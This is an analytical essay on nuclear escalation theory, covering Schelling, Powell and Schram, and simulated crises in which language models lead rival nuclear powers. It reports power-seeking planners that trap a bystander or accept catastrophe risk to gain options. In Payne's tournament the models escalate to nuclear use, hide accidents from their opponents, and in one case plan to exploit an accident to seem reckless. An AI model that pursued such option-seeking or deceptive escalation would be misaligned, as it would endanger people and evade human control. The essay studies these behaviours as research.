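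Harris and Suo then barred the agents from sharing a cell, so that one could block the other. Short-sighted agents became slightly less opposed (−0.45), because both do badly when adjacent. Agents with a discount rate of 0.99 became more opposed, from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI now had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor that the AI could reach in time to block. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as the discount rate rose above 0.9.

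The AI scores higher by staying near the corridor and keeping the option to block it than by actually blocking it. In reply to a reader's question about the experiments, Harris explained that the AI would have to stand in the entrance to trap the human, and so would lose its own freedom of movement. Strategists also distinguish between holding an option and using it, and here the distinction results from a calculation that no one designed to produce it.

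These experiments are limited as a model of war because the human never adjusts to the AI. An opponent that can't respond can't deter the AI, so the results apply best where one side is far faster or stronger. A conflict between two nuclear powers with similar planners would be closer to the four-rung game.

A war planner would also work for a country, and its actions would affect other countries that it was not fighting. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied a similar situation on a small scale in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They trained an AI assistant to increase one simulated person's empowerment, the measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future, while a second simulated person, a bystander, was in the same grid of rooms and hallways. The two people were not competing, since each earned a reward for reaching a goal square and both could stand on it at once.

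In one layout, the assistant freed its user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. Yang and colleagues then moved the goal and a key that each person had to collect first. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't leave the box. When Yang and colleagues let another assistant freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so more and more often, although its objective didn't mention the bystander.

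They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but the user earned significantly less. An equivalent war planner would count other countries' options along with its own country's. A government might accept this for neutral neighbors, but it is hard to imagine one accepting it for an enemy.

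Yang and colleagues designed their layouts to contain a bottleneck, and they say the harm does not occur in every layout. International politics also has bottlenecks, such as straits and mountain passes. A planner that seized one to give its own country more options would reduce everyone else's.

### Winning by giving up options

More options don't always bring more influence over an opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that a bargainer can gain power by making it impossible to back down, because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

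B can use this idea in the four-rung game. After A's purchase, B would get 2 points from the conventional war it faces, because A knows that B won't go nuclear. Suppose B installs a machine that launches a limited nuclear attack as soon as a conventional war begins, and makes sure A knows about it. Starting the war would now bring A only 4 points, so A stays in the crisis and B keeps its 4. B does better because it can no longer keep the war conventional, which it would prefer to do once the war began.

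The machine leaves B worse off if A hasn't heard of it or thinks it is a bluff, because B then ends up in a nuclear war worth 1 point. B gains from the machine only if the chance of this is below two-thirds. The threshold is that high only because the payoffs make a limited nuclear war just one point worse for B than a conventional one. If B valued it at −20, the chance would have to be below one in twelve.

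An option-maximizing planner in B's place would have no reason to install the machine, because B would have three rungs with or without it. B would lose the option of settling on conventional war but regain the option of staying in the crisis. A planner that ignored A's reaction would count only the lost option and reject the machine. A goal-directed planner with B's payoffs would gain 2 points by installing it. Schelling's argument therefore weakens the link between freedom of action and winning, since a planner that always protected its options would sometimes lose to one willing to give them up.

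Harris has a partial answer. He thinks it is valuable to keep the option of binding oneself, but that the value of using it depends on the circumstances. B could build the machine, show it to A and leave it switched off until it was needed. But a machine that B can switch off frightens A less, since A may expect B to switch it off.

The opponent can also commit itself to not backing down. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state that grabs territory can't back down, so if both states do it, they fight. They give the example of China and India, which each moved troops into disputed mountain areas in the late 1950s and went to war in 1962. Making war more terrible doesn't always make it less likely, because each side may grab more, believing the other will concede. They also describe an earlier model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which commitment is easy and nearly always works. Both sides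 then make the largest demand they can and almost never reach an agreement.

Kilgour and Zagare doubt that leaders behave this way. They point to the superpowers' extreme caution in the worst crises of the Cold War and argue that irrevocable commitment has never been a standard tool of crisis management. But human leaders may dislike giving up control for reasons that a planning program wouldn't share. An optimizer would install the machine whenever it calculated that doing so would improve its expected outcome.

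During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system similar to B's machine, known as Dead Hand, which checked sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people would find a nuclear threat more convincing if the launch were fully automated. They asked British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Everyone read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat in which either Putin would decide whether to launch or a computer would launch automatically.

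Explicit threats of both kinds worked better than vague ones. In the first survey, of 800 people, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. When a computer rather than Putin would decide, people put the chance of a nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher, and the share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20 percent instead of 11.

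A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz then surveyed 117 British members of Parliament, who put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 percent whether or not a computer was in charge, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented machine would be easier to justify.

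The experiments probably make the machine look more effective than it would be, because respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine was on without showing the enemy how to disable it. Compared with the vague warning, explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly, and these reactions could start an arms race.

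In the first survey, people also thought Russia was 13 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if a computer was in charge. The members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident could discourage governments from adopting such a system, but could also make the threat more effective by giving an enemy another reason to back down.

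## When escalation carries a risk neither side controls

Nobody starts an all-out war in the four-rung game, because one side would have to choose it knowing the consequences. In a real crisis, war can also start without either side's leaders choosing it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried nuclear weapons. The commander mistook the explosions for an attack and ordered his officers to ready the nuclear torpedoes, a decision in which neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had any say.

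### The threat that leaves something to chance

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) builds a theory of threats on risks of this kind. A state that threatens all-out war over a modest quarrel is threatening suicide, so its enemy has little reason to believe it. Schelling compares it to a person in a rowing boat who threatens to tip it over and drown both people aboard unless the other one rows. The threat becomes more convincing if he starts rocking the boat, because both may then drown even if he never decides to tip it over. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating such a risk, which both sides can recognize and neither fully controls.

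In its purest form, the threat would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner shows the box to the Russians, tells them the odds, and explains that nobody can stop it until they comply. The odds of war have to be low, since the box might go off before the Russians have had time to comply. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) make the same point about threats in general. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but threatening something enormous is still risky because threats can fail or go off by accident.

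Schelling thought that limited wars could raise the risk of all-out war. To raise that risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping the war under control, such as introducing a new weapon, widening the area of fighting or taking on a headstrong ally. It can't just announce that the risk has risen from 2 to 7 percent. He pictured NATO's forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, with the daily chance of all-out war rising as the enemy moved from one to the next. A side with little hope of winning a limited war could therefore still intimidate its enemy by fighting one.

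How much of this risk a state will run depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 10 points to A, giving in is worth 0, and nuclear war is worth -100. If A can win by holding out, it should accept a total risk of war of up to 10/110, or about 9 percent. B values winning twice as much, so its limit is 20/120, or about 17 percent. Once the shared risk passes 9 percent, A does better to give in, even if its forces are superior on every rung. Better forces would raise A's limit only if they made nuclear war less damaging to A, as Kroenig supposed larger arsenals do. Cutting A's loss from 100 to 60 raises its limit to 14 percent, still below B's.

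This makes a crisis a contest of resolve, though the more resolved side doesn't always win. The political scientist Robert Powell assumed in an earlier model, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, that neither side knows the other's resolve. He found that a state's chance of prevailing may fall as its resolve rises, and that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable.

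### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

Military strength plays almost no part in standard accounts of brinkmanship. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, objected that this was mostly an assumption and built a model in which strength matters. In his model, bringing more power to bear improves a state's chance of winning if events stay under control, but also makes it more likely that events will get out of control.

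The challenger moves first and chooses how much power to use, represented in the model as p, its chance of winning a conventional fight. The defender sees p and then sets r(p), the risk that the fight will turn nuclear. The defender can raise this risk without changing p, much as a government can raise its nuclear alert level during a war.

In a hypothetical example of how the choices interact, the challenger gains 10 points if it wins and loses 100 in a nuclear war. A force of strength p creates a 0.1 × p² risk of nuclear war, which the defender can triple.

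- If the defender won't add any risk, the challenger uses power until a little more would add as much in expected losses as in expected gains. That happens at a p of about 0.47, with a nuclear risk of 2.2 percent.
- A more resolved defender would answer the same force by tripling the risk to 6.6 percent. The challenger would accept no more than 4.5 percent for a 47 percent chance of winning, so it would have to back down.
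- With a smaller force, at a p of 0.32, even the tripled risk is only 3.1 percent, which the challenger would tolerate. The defender then has nothing to gain by raising it.

The larger force is worth 2.4 points on average against a defender that adds no risk and nothing against a resolved one. The smaller force is worth about 2.2 against either. The challenger should therefore use the smaller force if it thinks the chance of facing a resolved defender is above about 10 percent. Powell's main result has the same form, in that the challenger brings less power to bear when resolve is more likely to favor the defender.

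If the basic risk were 0.2 × p² instead, a challenger facing no added risk would choose a p of only 0.24. Powell similarly finds that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low ones. Strategists call the wider idea the stability-instability paradox, meaning that a safer nuclear balance can leave states freer to fight conventional wars.

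*Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), the Saltzman Institute's summary of a lecture by Powell, describes an earlier version of the model. In that version, brinkmanship crises occur only when the two sides don't both know whose resolve is greater. The challenger may then use a great deal of power, and both sides may run a high risk of disaster. A war planner that overestimates its side's resolve would be prone to taking such risks.

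The trade-off reduces the value of escalation dominance. A state that would win on a higher rung may still do worse by going there, because its adversary can exploit the more dangerous crisis. *Threading the Needle* (2025) suggests a way around this for states that want to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. One condition for success is a limited conventional option, an attack that can achieve its military purpose without crossing the thresholds the attacker wants to avoid. Threatening such an attack relies on the prospect of winning something specific, rather than on the fear of what might follow, as Schelling's trip wires do.

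### Shorter wars and milder measures

In *Appendix For “Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance”* (2025), the political scientist Peter Schram objects to two of Powell's assumptions. He argues that a defender might only pretend to have raised the nuclear risk, and that stationing troops as a trip wire would affect who wins the war as well as how dangerous it is. The main article, *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), assumes instead that nuclear risk depends on how long a war lasts.

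Here the defender moves first and chooses its conventional forces, and p is now the defender's chance of winning. The challenger decides whether to start a conflict, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Once a war begins, neither side makes any more choices. The war continues until one side wins or an accident turns it nuclear. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for accidents. The chance of a nuclear ending is:

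n × p(1 − p) / (α + n × p(1 − p))

In this formula, n measures how accident-prone the two nuclear forces are, and α (alpha) measures how quickly conventional wars end. With the values Schram uses in one illustration (n = 0.04 and α = 0.1), a war between equals turns nuclear 9 percent of the time. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, it does so 3.5 percent of the time.

To deter the challenger, the defender needs enough forces that it would be willing to fight and that the challenger would expect to be worse off fighting. More nuclear risk makes war worse for both sides, so the challenger is easier to deter but the defender is less willing to fight. The table shows the chance of winning that the defender needs for deterrence, using Schram's formulas and costs and mostly invented values for the territory.

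| | Lower nuclear risk (n = 0.02) | Higher nuclear risk (n = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides value the territory highly | 74% | 51% |
| Both sides value it less | 36% | 50% |

Schram thinks nuclear risk reduced the conventional forces that NATO needed in West Germany. Vietnam may have been the opposite case, because using tactical nuclear weapons there would have made the war more dangerous for the United States too, and it might then have needed even more troops to be willing to fight.

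Schram agrees with Powell that nuclear risk makes war rarer. But states in Powell's model respond to greater risk by using less force, while those in Schram's sometimes use more, because a lopsided war ends sooner. In 1956, after revolutionaries took power in Hungary, the Soviet Union feared a confrontation with the West. It sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and defeated the revolution in eight days. Schram interprets the size of the invasion as an attempt to finish before the West could become involved. It is equally possible that Soviet leaders wanted to be sure of winning.

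The conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that short wars are safer. Schram says future work should examine wars in which a larger first strike or faster decisions make nuclear escalation more likely. RAND's warning about rapid attacks on enemy command systems suggests that such wars are realistic. The model also excludes deliberate nuclear attacks and disputes over a state's survival, and allows only the defender to arm.

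A planner also has trouble judging its enemy's resolve when a risky action is useful in itself. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, distinguish contests of nerves, in which states compete by running risks, from contests of capabilities, in which they use measures that are costly and useful in themselves. For instance, Western governments send weapons to Ukraine mainly because the weapons help Ukraine fight, even though sending them carries some risk of a wider war.

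In their example, a challenger tries to take something worth 1 point to the defender. A mild response saves 40 percent of it with a 5 percent risk of all-out war, and a strong response saves 75 percent with a 20 percent risk. In the contest of nerves, a less resolved defender loses 2 points in an all-out war and a more resolved one loses 1. In the contest of capabilities, they lose 0.3 and 0.1 points in a war, and each response also directly subtracts points, by an amount that depends on the defender. The table shows each defender's expected result.

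| | Mild response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Contest of nerves, less resolved | **0.28** | 0.20 |
| Contest of nerves, more resolved | 0.33 | **0.40** |
| Contest of capabilities, less resolved | −0.085 | **0.04** |
| Contest of capabilities, more resolved | **0.275** | 0.18 |

The more resolved defender takes the greater risk in the contest of nerves and the smaller one in the contest of capabilities, where responding mildly saves it 0.3 points in direct costs but saves the less resolved defender only 0.05. Kenkel and Schram prove that the pattern in the contest of nerves holds however the two sides bargain. In contests of capabilities it can reverse, depending on whether resolved states also have low direct costs for limited measures. They consider this an empirical question whose answer varies from case to case. A program that treated every risky move as a sign of resolve would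 sometimes mistake the less resolved side for the more resolved one.

### Which crises dominance can decide

A 2019 typology by two political scientists helps show where each of these theories applies. It sorts nuclear crises by whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and by whether leaders can control how far the conflict escalates.

| Type of crisis | Reason to use nuclear weapons first? | Can leaders control escalation? | Example | What mostly decides it |
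|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | No | Yes | India and China at Doklam, 2017 | Conventional forces |
| Staircase | Yes | Yes | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces if the crisis climbs |
| Brinkmanship | No | No | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Resolve |
| Firestorm | Yes | No | A possible war between the United States and North Korea | Nuclear forces |

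Escalation dominance should matter most in a staircase crisis, which is essentially Kahn's ladder. Leaders escalate deliberately, so a state gains leverage if it can win on the next rung. In a stability-instability crisis, neither side expects nuclear use, so superiority on the upper rungs adds little to a conventional advantage.

Dominance should matter least in brinkmanship crises. In 1962 the United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union, but Kennedy doubted that this was much use when the Soviets could still destroy American cities. Both leaders had more to fear from events like the one on the submarine. Using a numerical model of brinkmanship, Dixit and colleagues conclude that the crisis came very close to disaster. In a firestorm, nuclear superiority might reduce a country's losses, but neither side could choose the level at which to settle, which dominance also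 requires.

Classifying a crisis can be hard, even afterward. At Kargil, India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, although this led to more Indian casualties. Schram thinks Powell's model explains that restraint. Under the typology, India held back because Pakistan had made a fairly clear and deliberate threat to use nuclear weapons if Indian forces crossed the line, which left little to chance. A planner that mistook a brinkmanship crisis for a staircase crisis would rely on a superiority that couldn't protect it.

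### Small risks and long horizons

A small risk adds up when it recurs. If each turn on a rung carries a risk r of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in t turns is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. A 2 percent risk per turn reaches 6 percent over three turns and 33 percent over 20, while a 0.1 percent risk reaches only 2 percent over 20. Schelling proposed threatening an enemy with a 1 percent risk for each week of defiance, if the enemy could comply soon enough to keep the total tolerable. The total would be 3 percent after three weeks and 41 percent after a year.

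The weight an optimizing planner gives such a risk depends on its discount factor, γ. Suppose a safe rung yields 1 point a turn forever, while a higher rung yields a larger amount, w, but carries a chance r each turn of catastrophe, a terminal state worth nothing. The safe rung is then worth 1/(1 − γ) and the risky rung w/(1 − γ(1 − r)), so the planner should settle on the risky rung only if w is greater than 1 + γr/(1 − γ).

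| Discount rate | Pay needed at a 2% risk per turn | Pay needed at a 0.1% risk per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.001 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 2.98 | 1.10 |
| 0.999 | 21 | 2.0 |

A short-sighted planner will accept a 2 percent risk of catastrophe every turn for a reward 2 percent higher than a safe rung offers. A planner with a discount factor of 0.999 needs a reward 21 times as high. As the discount factor approaches 1, no finite reward is enough, because a planner that stays on a risky rung forever will eventually meet catastrophe.

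A planner with a long horizon might still pass through a dangerous rung to reach something better. Suppose an option-maximizing planner can reach three lasting outcomes now, for a POWER of 0.75, or nine, for 0.90, after some time on a rung with a 2 percent risk of annihilation per turn. If annihilation is worth nothing under any goal, the planner should go ahead only if the passage takes nine turns or fewer. A 20-turn passage would lower its expected POWER to 0.60. But if annihilation counts as one more outcome, worth 0.5 on average across the planner's random goals, the 20-turn passage scores 0.77. The planner would then accept a one in three chance of annihilation to gain more options.

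Staying on a low rung can be dangerous too. A tense standoff with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe per turn has a 39 percent chance of ending in catastrophe over 100 turns, compared with 18 percent for ten turns on a higher rung at 2 percent per turn. If escalating reliably ended the standoff that quickly, a careful planner with a long horizon would escalate, for much the same reason that Schram's states use overwhelming force. If escalating only prolonged the crisis, the planner should stay where it was.

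Deadlines remove the restraint in a different way. Suppose a program earns 1 point per turn on a safe rung and 1.2 on a rung with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe per turn, and nothing after the deadline counts. Climbing gains 0.2 points now but loses, on average, 2 percent of the points still to come, so it is worthwhile only when fewer than 10 points remain. The program therefore stays on the safe rung until it has ten turns left, then climbs and stays there. Over those ten turns the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If the risk were only 0.1 percent per turn, the program would climb 183 turns before the deadline, and the total chance of catastrophe would be almost the same, at 17 percent, because the program would run the smaller risk for longer.

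The program climbs because its objective assigns no value to the world after the last turn. This is common in war games, and their designers probably don't mean it as a statement of values. An explicit penalty for catastrophe would help. At a 2 percent risk, any penalty above 10 points would keep the program on the safe rung even on the final turn. At a 0.1 percent risk, the penalty would have to be more than 200 points.

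All of this assumes that the planner knows the risk. Schelling thought that nobody in a crisis can tell exactly how great the risk is, or how much another step adds to it. Experience is a poor guide, because a planner that spends 20 turns on a rung with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe per turn will see no catastrophe about two times out of three. If it learns from a simulation in which nuclear war begins only when a player orders it, it will never see war start by accident, and even a long planning horizon will give it no reason to avoid the rung.

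## What language models have done in simulated crises

The planners discussed so far have had written objectives, so anyone can calculate why they escalate. Language models have no written objective for fighting a war. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, then trained further to give answers people approve of. Since 2024, researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries and recorded how far they escalate. If the models escalate to gain or keep options, the theory of power-seeking describes what real systems already do. But they might also escalate because the game rewards it, because the prompt encourages it, or because they learned from strategists who would have done the same.

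Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in one of the first of these experiments, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. According to the team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and in some cases led to nuclear use. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a US–China war game without nuclear weapons and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

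### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran language models through whole simulated crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. One state, Alpha, had more and better nuclear weapons, while its rival, Beta, had a far larger army.

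Every turn, each side chose from the same 30 options without seeing the other's choice. The options were eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven kinds of non-nuclear pressure and ten nuclear steps, up to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Before acting, a model had to assess the situation, forecast its opponent's move and announce an intention, which it did not have to follow.

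The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three rungs higher. The program told only that model that the escalation was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
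| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the rung for limited nuclear use, or a higher one, in 95 percent of games. The models probably fired nuclear weapons in fewer games than that, because two of the higher rungs are only threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

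Long games also make rare choices look common when they are counted per game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that according to Payne's figures even the most aggressive model chose these rungs at most 11 percent of the time. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player that chose these rungs on 11 percent of turns, independently each time, would choose them at least once in about 85 percent of 16-turn games.

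Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but no model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest choice they made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time.

Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included announcements and shows of force. At the threshold of tactical nuclear use, they did so 18 percent of the time, although a table in Payne's appendix gives 4 of 28 cases, or 14 percent. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a plain-language summary of the tournament, wrongly gives 25 percent as the figure for tactical strikes.

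GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's numerical scale rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning). Against the other models, it won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used one and won.

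GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the program escalated both to all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only escalate a crisis and that Payne counted them in his totals for the models' behavior. The objection is fair, and it weakens any comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude at the top of the escalation ladder.

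Accidents, which neither side controlled, occurred in 46 turns across 18 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. The models also mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate acts. Gemini planned to use one of its own accidents to seem more reckless than it was.

### Dominance as willingness

The models used the term "escalation dominance" themselves. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had it "because they're willing to accept higher risks than I am". In a game against itself, Claude wrote that its superior nuclear arsenal gave it escalation dominance. Claude therefore attributed escalation dominance to willingness in one game and to capability in the other.

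By escalation dominance, Payne mostly means willingness to escalate. He describes it as the ability to credibly threaten escalation, but he attributes Claude's success to its readiness to move to high rungs of the escalation ladder before its opponents did, and says this validates Kahn. Kahn and RAND start from what each side is able to do. By their definitions, neither state in this game dominated the whole ladder, since Alpha was stronger on the nuclear rungs and Beta on the conventional ones. Payne's usage is closer to AlUbaydli's, which includes a side's tolerance for punishment.

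Capability did little for GPT-5.2 without the willingness to use it. In the open-ended games it had nuclear superiority, with 57 percent of the two sides' combined nuclear power, but it lost all four games against other models. Payne presents this as a challenge to structural realism, the theory that material power decides conflicts between states. It is less of a challenge to Kahn, who thought dominance depended on expectations as well as forces.

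Capability may still have influenced how often each side escalated. Accidents could happen only after a nuclear choice, and 34 of the 46 accident turns affected Alpha, the state with the better nuclear weapons. This suggests that Alpha chose nuclear options more often, as one would expect from a planner that is strong only near the top of the escalation ladder. But Alpha was also the designated aggressor in every game, so the effect of its capability can't be separated from the effect of its role.

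The models' talk about options is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 wanted to avoid losing territory at the deadline, and it described its campaign of tactical strikes as a way to "deny them freedom of action" and force a halt before the final turn. The phrase sounds like Beaufre's account of strategy, but it refers to the enemy's freedom. In another game Claude wrote that a limited nuclear strike would keep "the door open for de-escalation", treating the value of that option as a reason not to escalate further.

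Most of the reasons Payne quotes concern credibility, reputation and the fear of losing. A good reputation can be a kind of power, since it gives a state more ways to get what it wants later. But the scenarios already specified that allies were watching and that backing down would bring further challenges, so a model that repeated this may have been following its instructions rather than discovering that reputation was useful.

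### What the game rewarded

The scoring is a simpler explanation for much of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points won the game. When Claude played itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later, that copy threatened the enemy's cities while the other made a lesser nuclear threat, and the copy that had been behind won outright. The models couldn't see the numbers behind the options, but they saw how the territory changed after each turn and could learn the pattern.

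Other rules had similar effects. A threat against cities was worth no more than a lesser nuclear threat until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one first. The program declared mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A state that launched an all-out war alone gained territory, and both of GPT-5.2's accidental wars ended in victories over Gemini. But in the four-rung game, all-out war was a disaster for both sides.

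The two sides also couldn't negotiate a settlement. A game ended in a knockout, surrender or mutual destruction, or when time ran out. Payne finds it puzzling that no model ever made a concession, and suggests that training may have made it impossible for the models to learn to surrender, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations. Both are possible, but under these rules a concession only gave territory to the other side, so a good optimizer wouldn't have made one either.

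The scoring can't fully explain how the models behaved, because all three played by the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, neither copy went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude repeatedly reached the rung for threatening cities but never the one for destroying them, though a lone attack would have gained it more territory.

Claude's restraint at the top of the escalation ladder resembles that of an option-maximizing planner, which holds its last option without using it. A goal-directed planner that feared a simultaneous launch would also stop there, and so would a model whose training discouraged mass killing. Payne thinks such training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, though he admits he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training reinforces the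 ones they prefer, which may favor calm and diplomatic answers.

### Deadlines and scenarios

Payne's four deadline scenarios also had more alarming prompts. One told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another said that defeat would mean the end of the government, with its leaders in prison or dead, and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of these scenarios.

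Some evidence suggests that the deadline itself contributed to escalation. Payne mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the program did not enforce a time limit. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in those rounds, even though the prompt said that survival required striking first. Payne gives no figures for these rounds.

Other evidence suggests that the prompt's wording mattered. All the models were told that the open-ended games could last no more than 40 turns. In a game against GPT-5.2 that reached turn 40, Claude announced on that turn that it would move nuclear weapons forward, then threatened the enemy's cities instead. GPT-5.2's game against itself also reached turn 40, but the copy that was slightly behind did not escalate sharply at the end. A planner that cared only about the final score would have. GPT-5.2 seems to have needed a prompt that described defeat as final,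 and not just a last turn, before it would escalate that way.

Payne suggests that restraint "preserves optionality" when there is always another turn. This is the closest he comes to the theory of power-seeking, but it explains GPT-5.2's open-ended games poorly. The model kept losing territory, so waiting reduced its options, and it often described its worsening position accurately without changing course.

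A planner seeking options might gamble before a deadline because its chance to gain them is running out. A planner that just wanted territory would do the same, so we can't tell the two apart from the deadline games.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models without scoring, an opponent or right answers, which removes the rewards of a game. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI published it in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times.

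In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up from 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of a model's answers. Almost all of these were threats. No model chose nuclear use more than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

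These rates are not comparable with Payne's, because a model has one chance to use nuclear weapons in a single answer but many in a game. A player with a 2 percent chance per turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still well below the rates in Payne's tournament, which is consistent with the idea that his scoring and scenarios encouraged escalation.

The benchmark also covers acquiring nuclear weapons, which is probably the best test of option-seeking in any of these studies. Nuclear weapons give a state more ways to escalate, so a planner that maximizes its options should usually want them unless the attempt would provoke an attack or cost too much. Claude, ERNIE and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose non-proliferation every time, and GLM, the least consistent model, chose it 99 percent of the time.

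The result is strong evidence against a general drive to gain options in these models, but the wording may have contributed to it. The models had to choose between pursuing "proliferation" and "non-proliferation", and few people use the first word for something they approve of. Some of the countries would also have had good reasons to fear the consequences of building a bomb.

Refusals of arms control look more like option-seeking. GLM declined to cooperate with agreements limiting nuclear weapons or their spread 72 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 69 percent of the time. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A planner trying to keep its options open without using them would behave this way.

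Some of the refusals in the main test may simply have been objections to cooperating unconditionally, because the question offered only two answers. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

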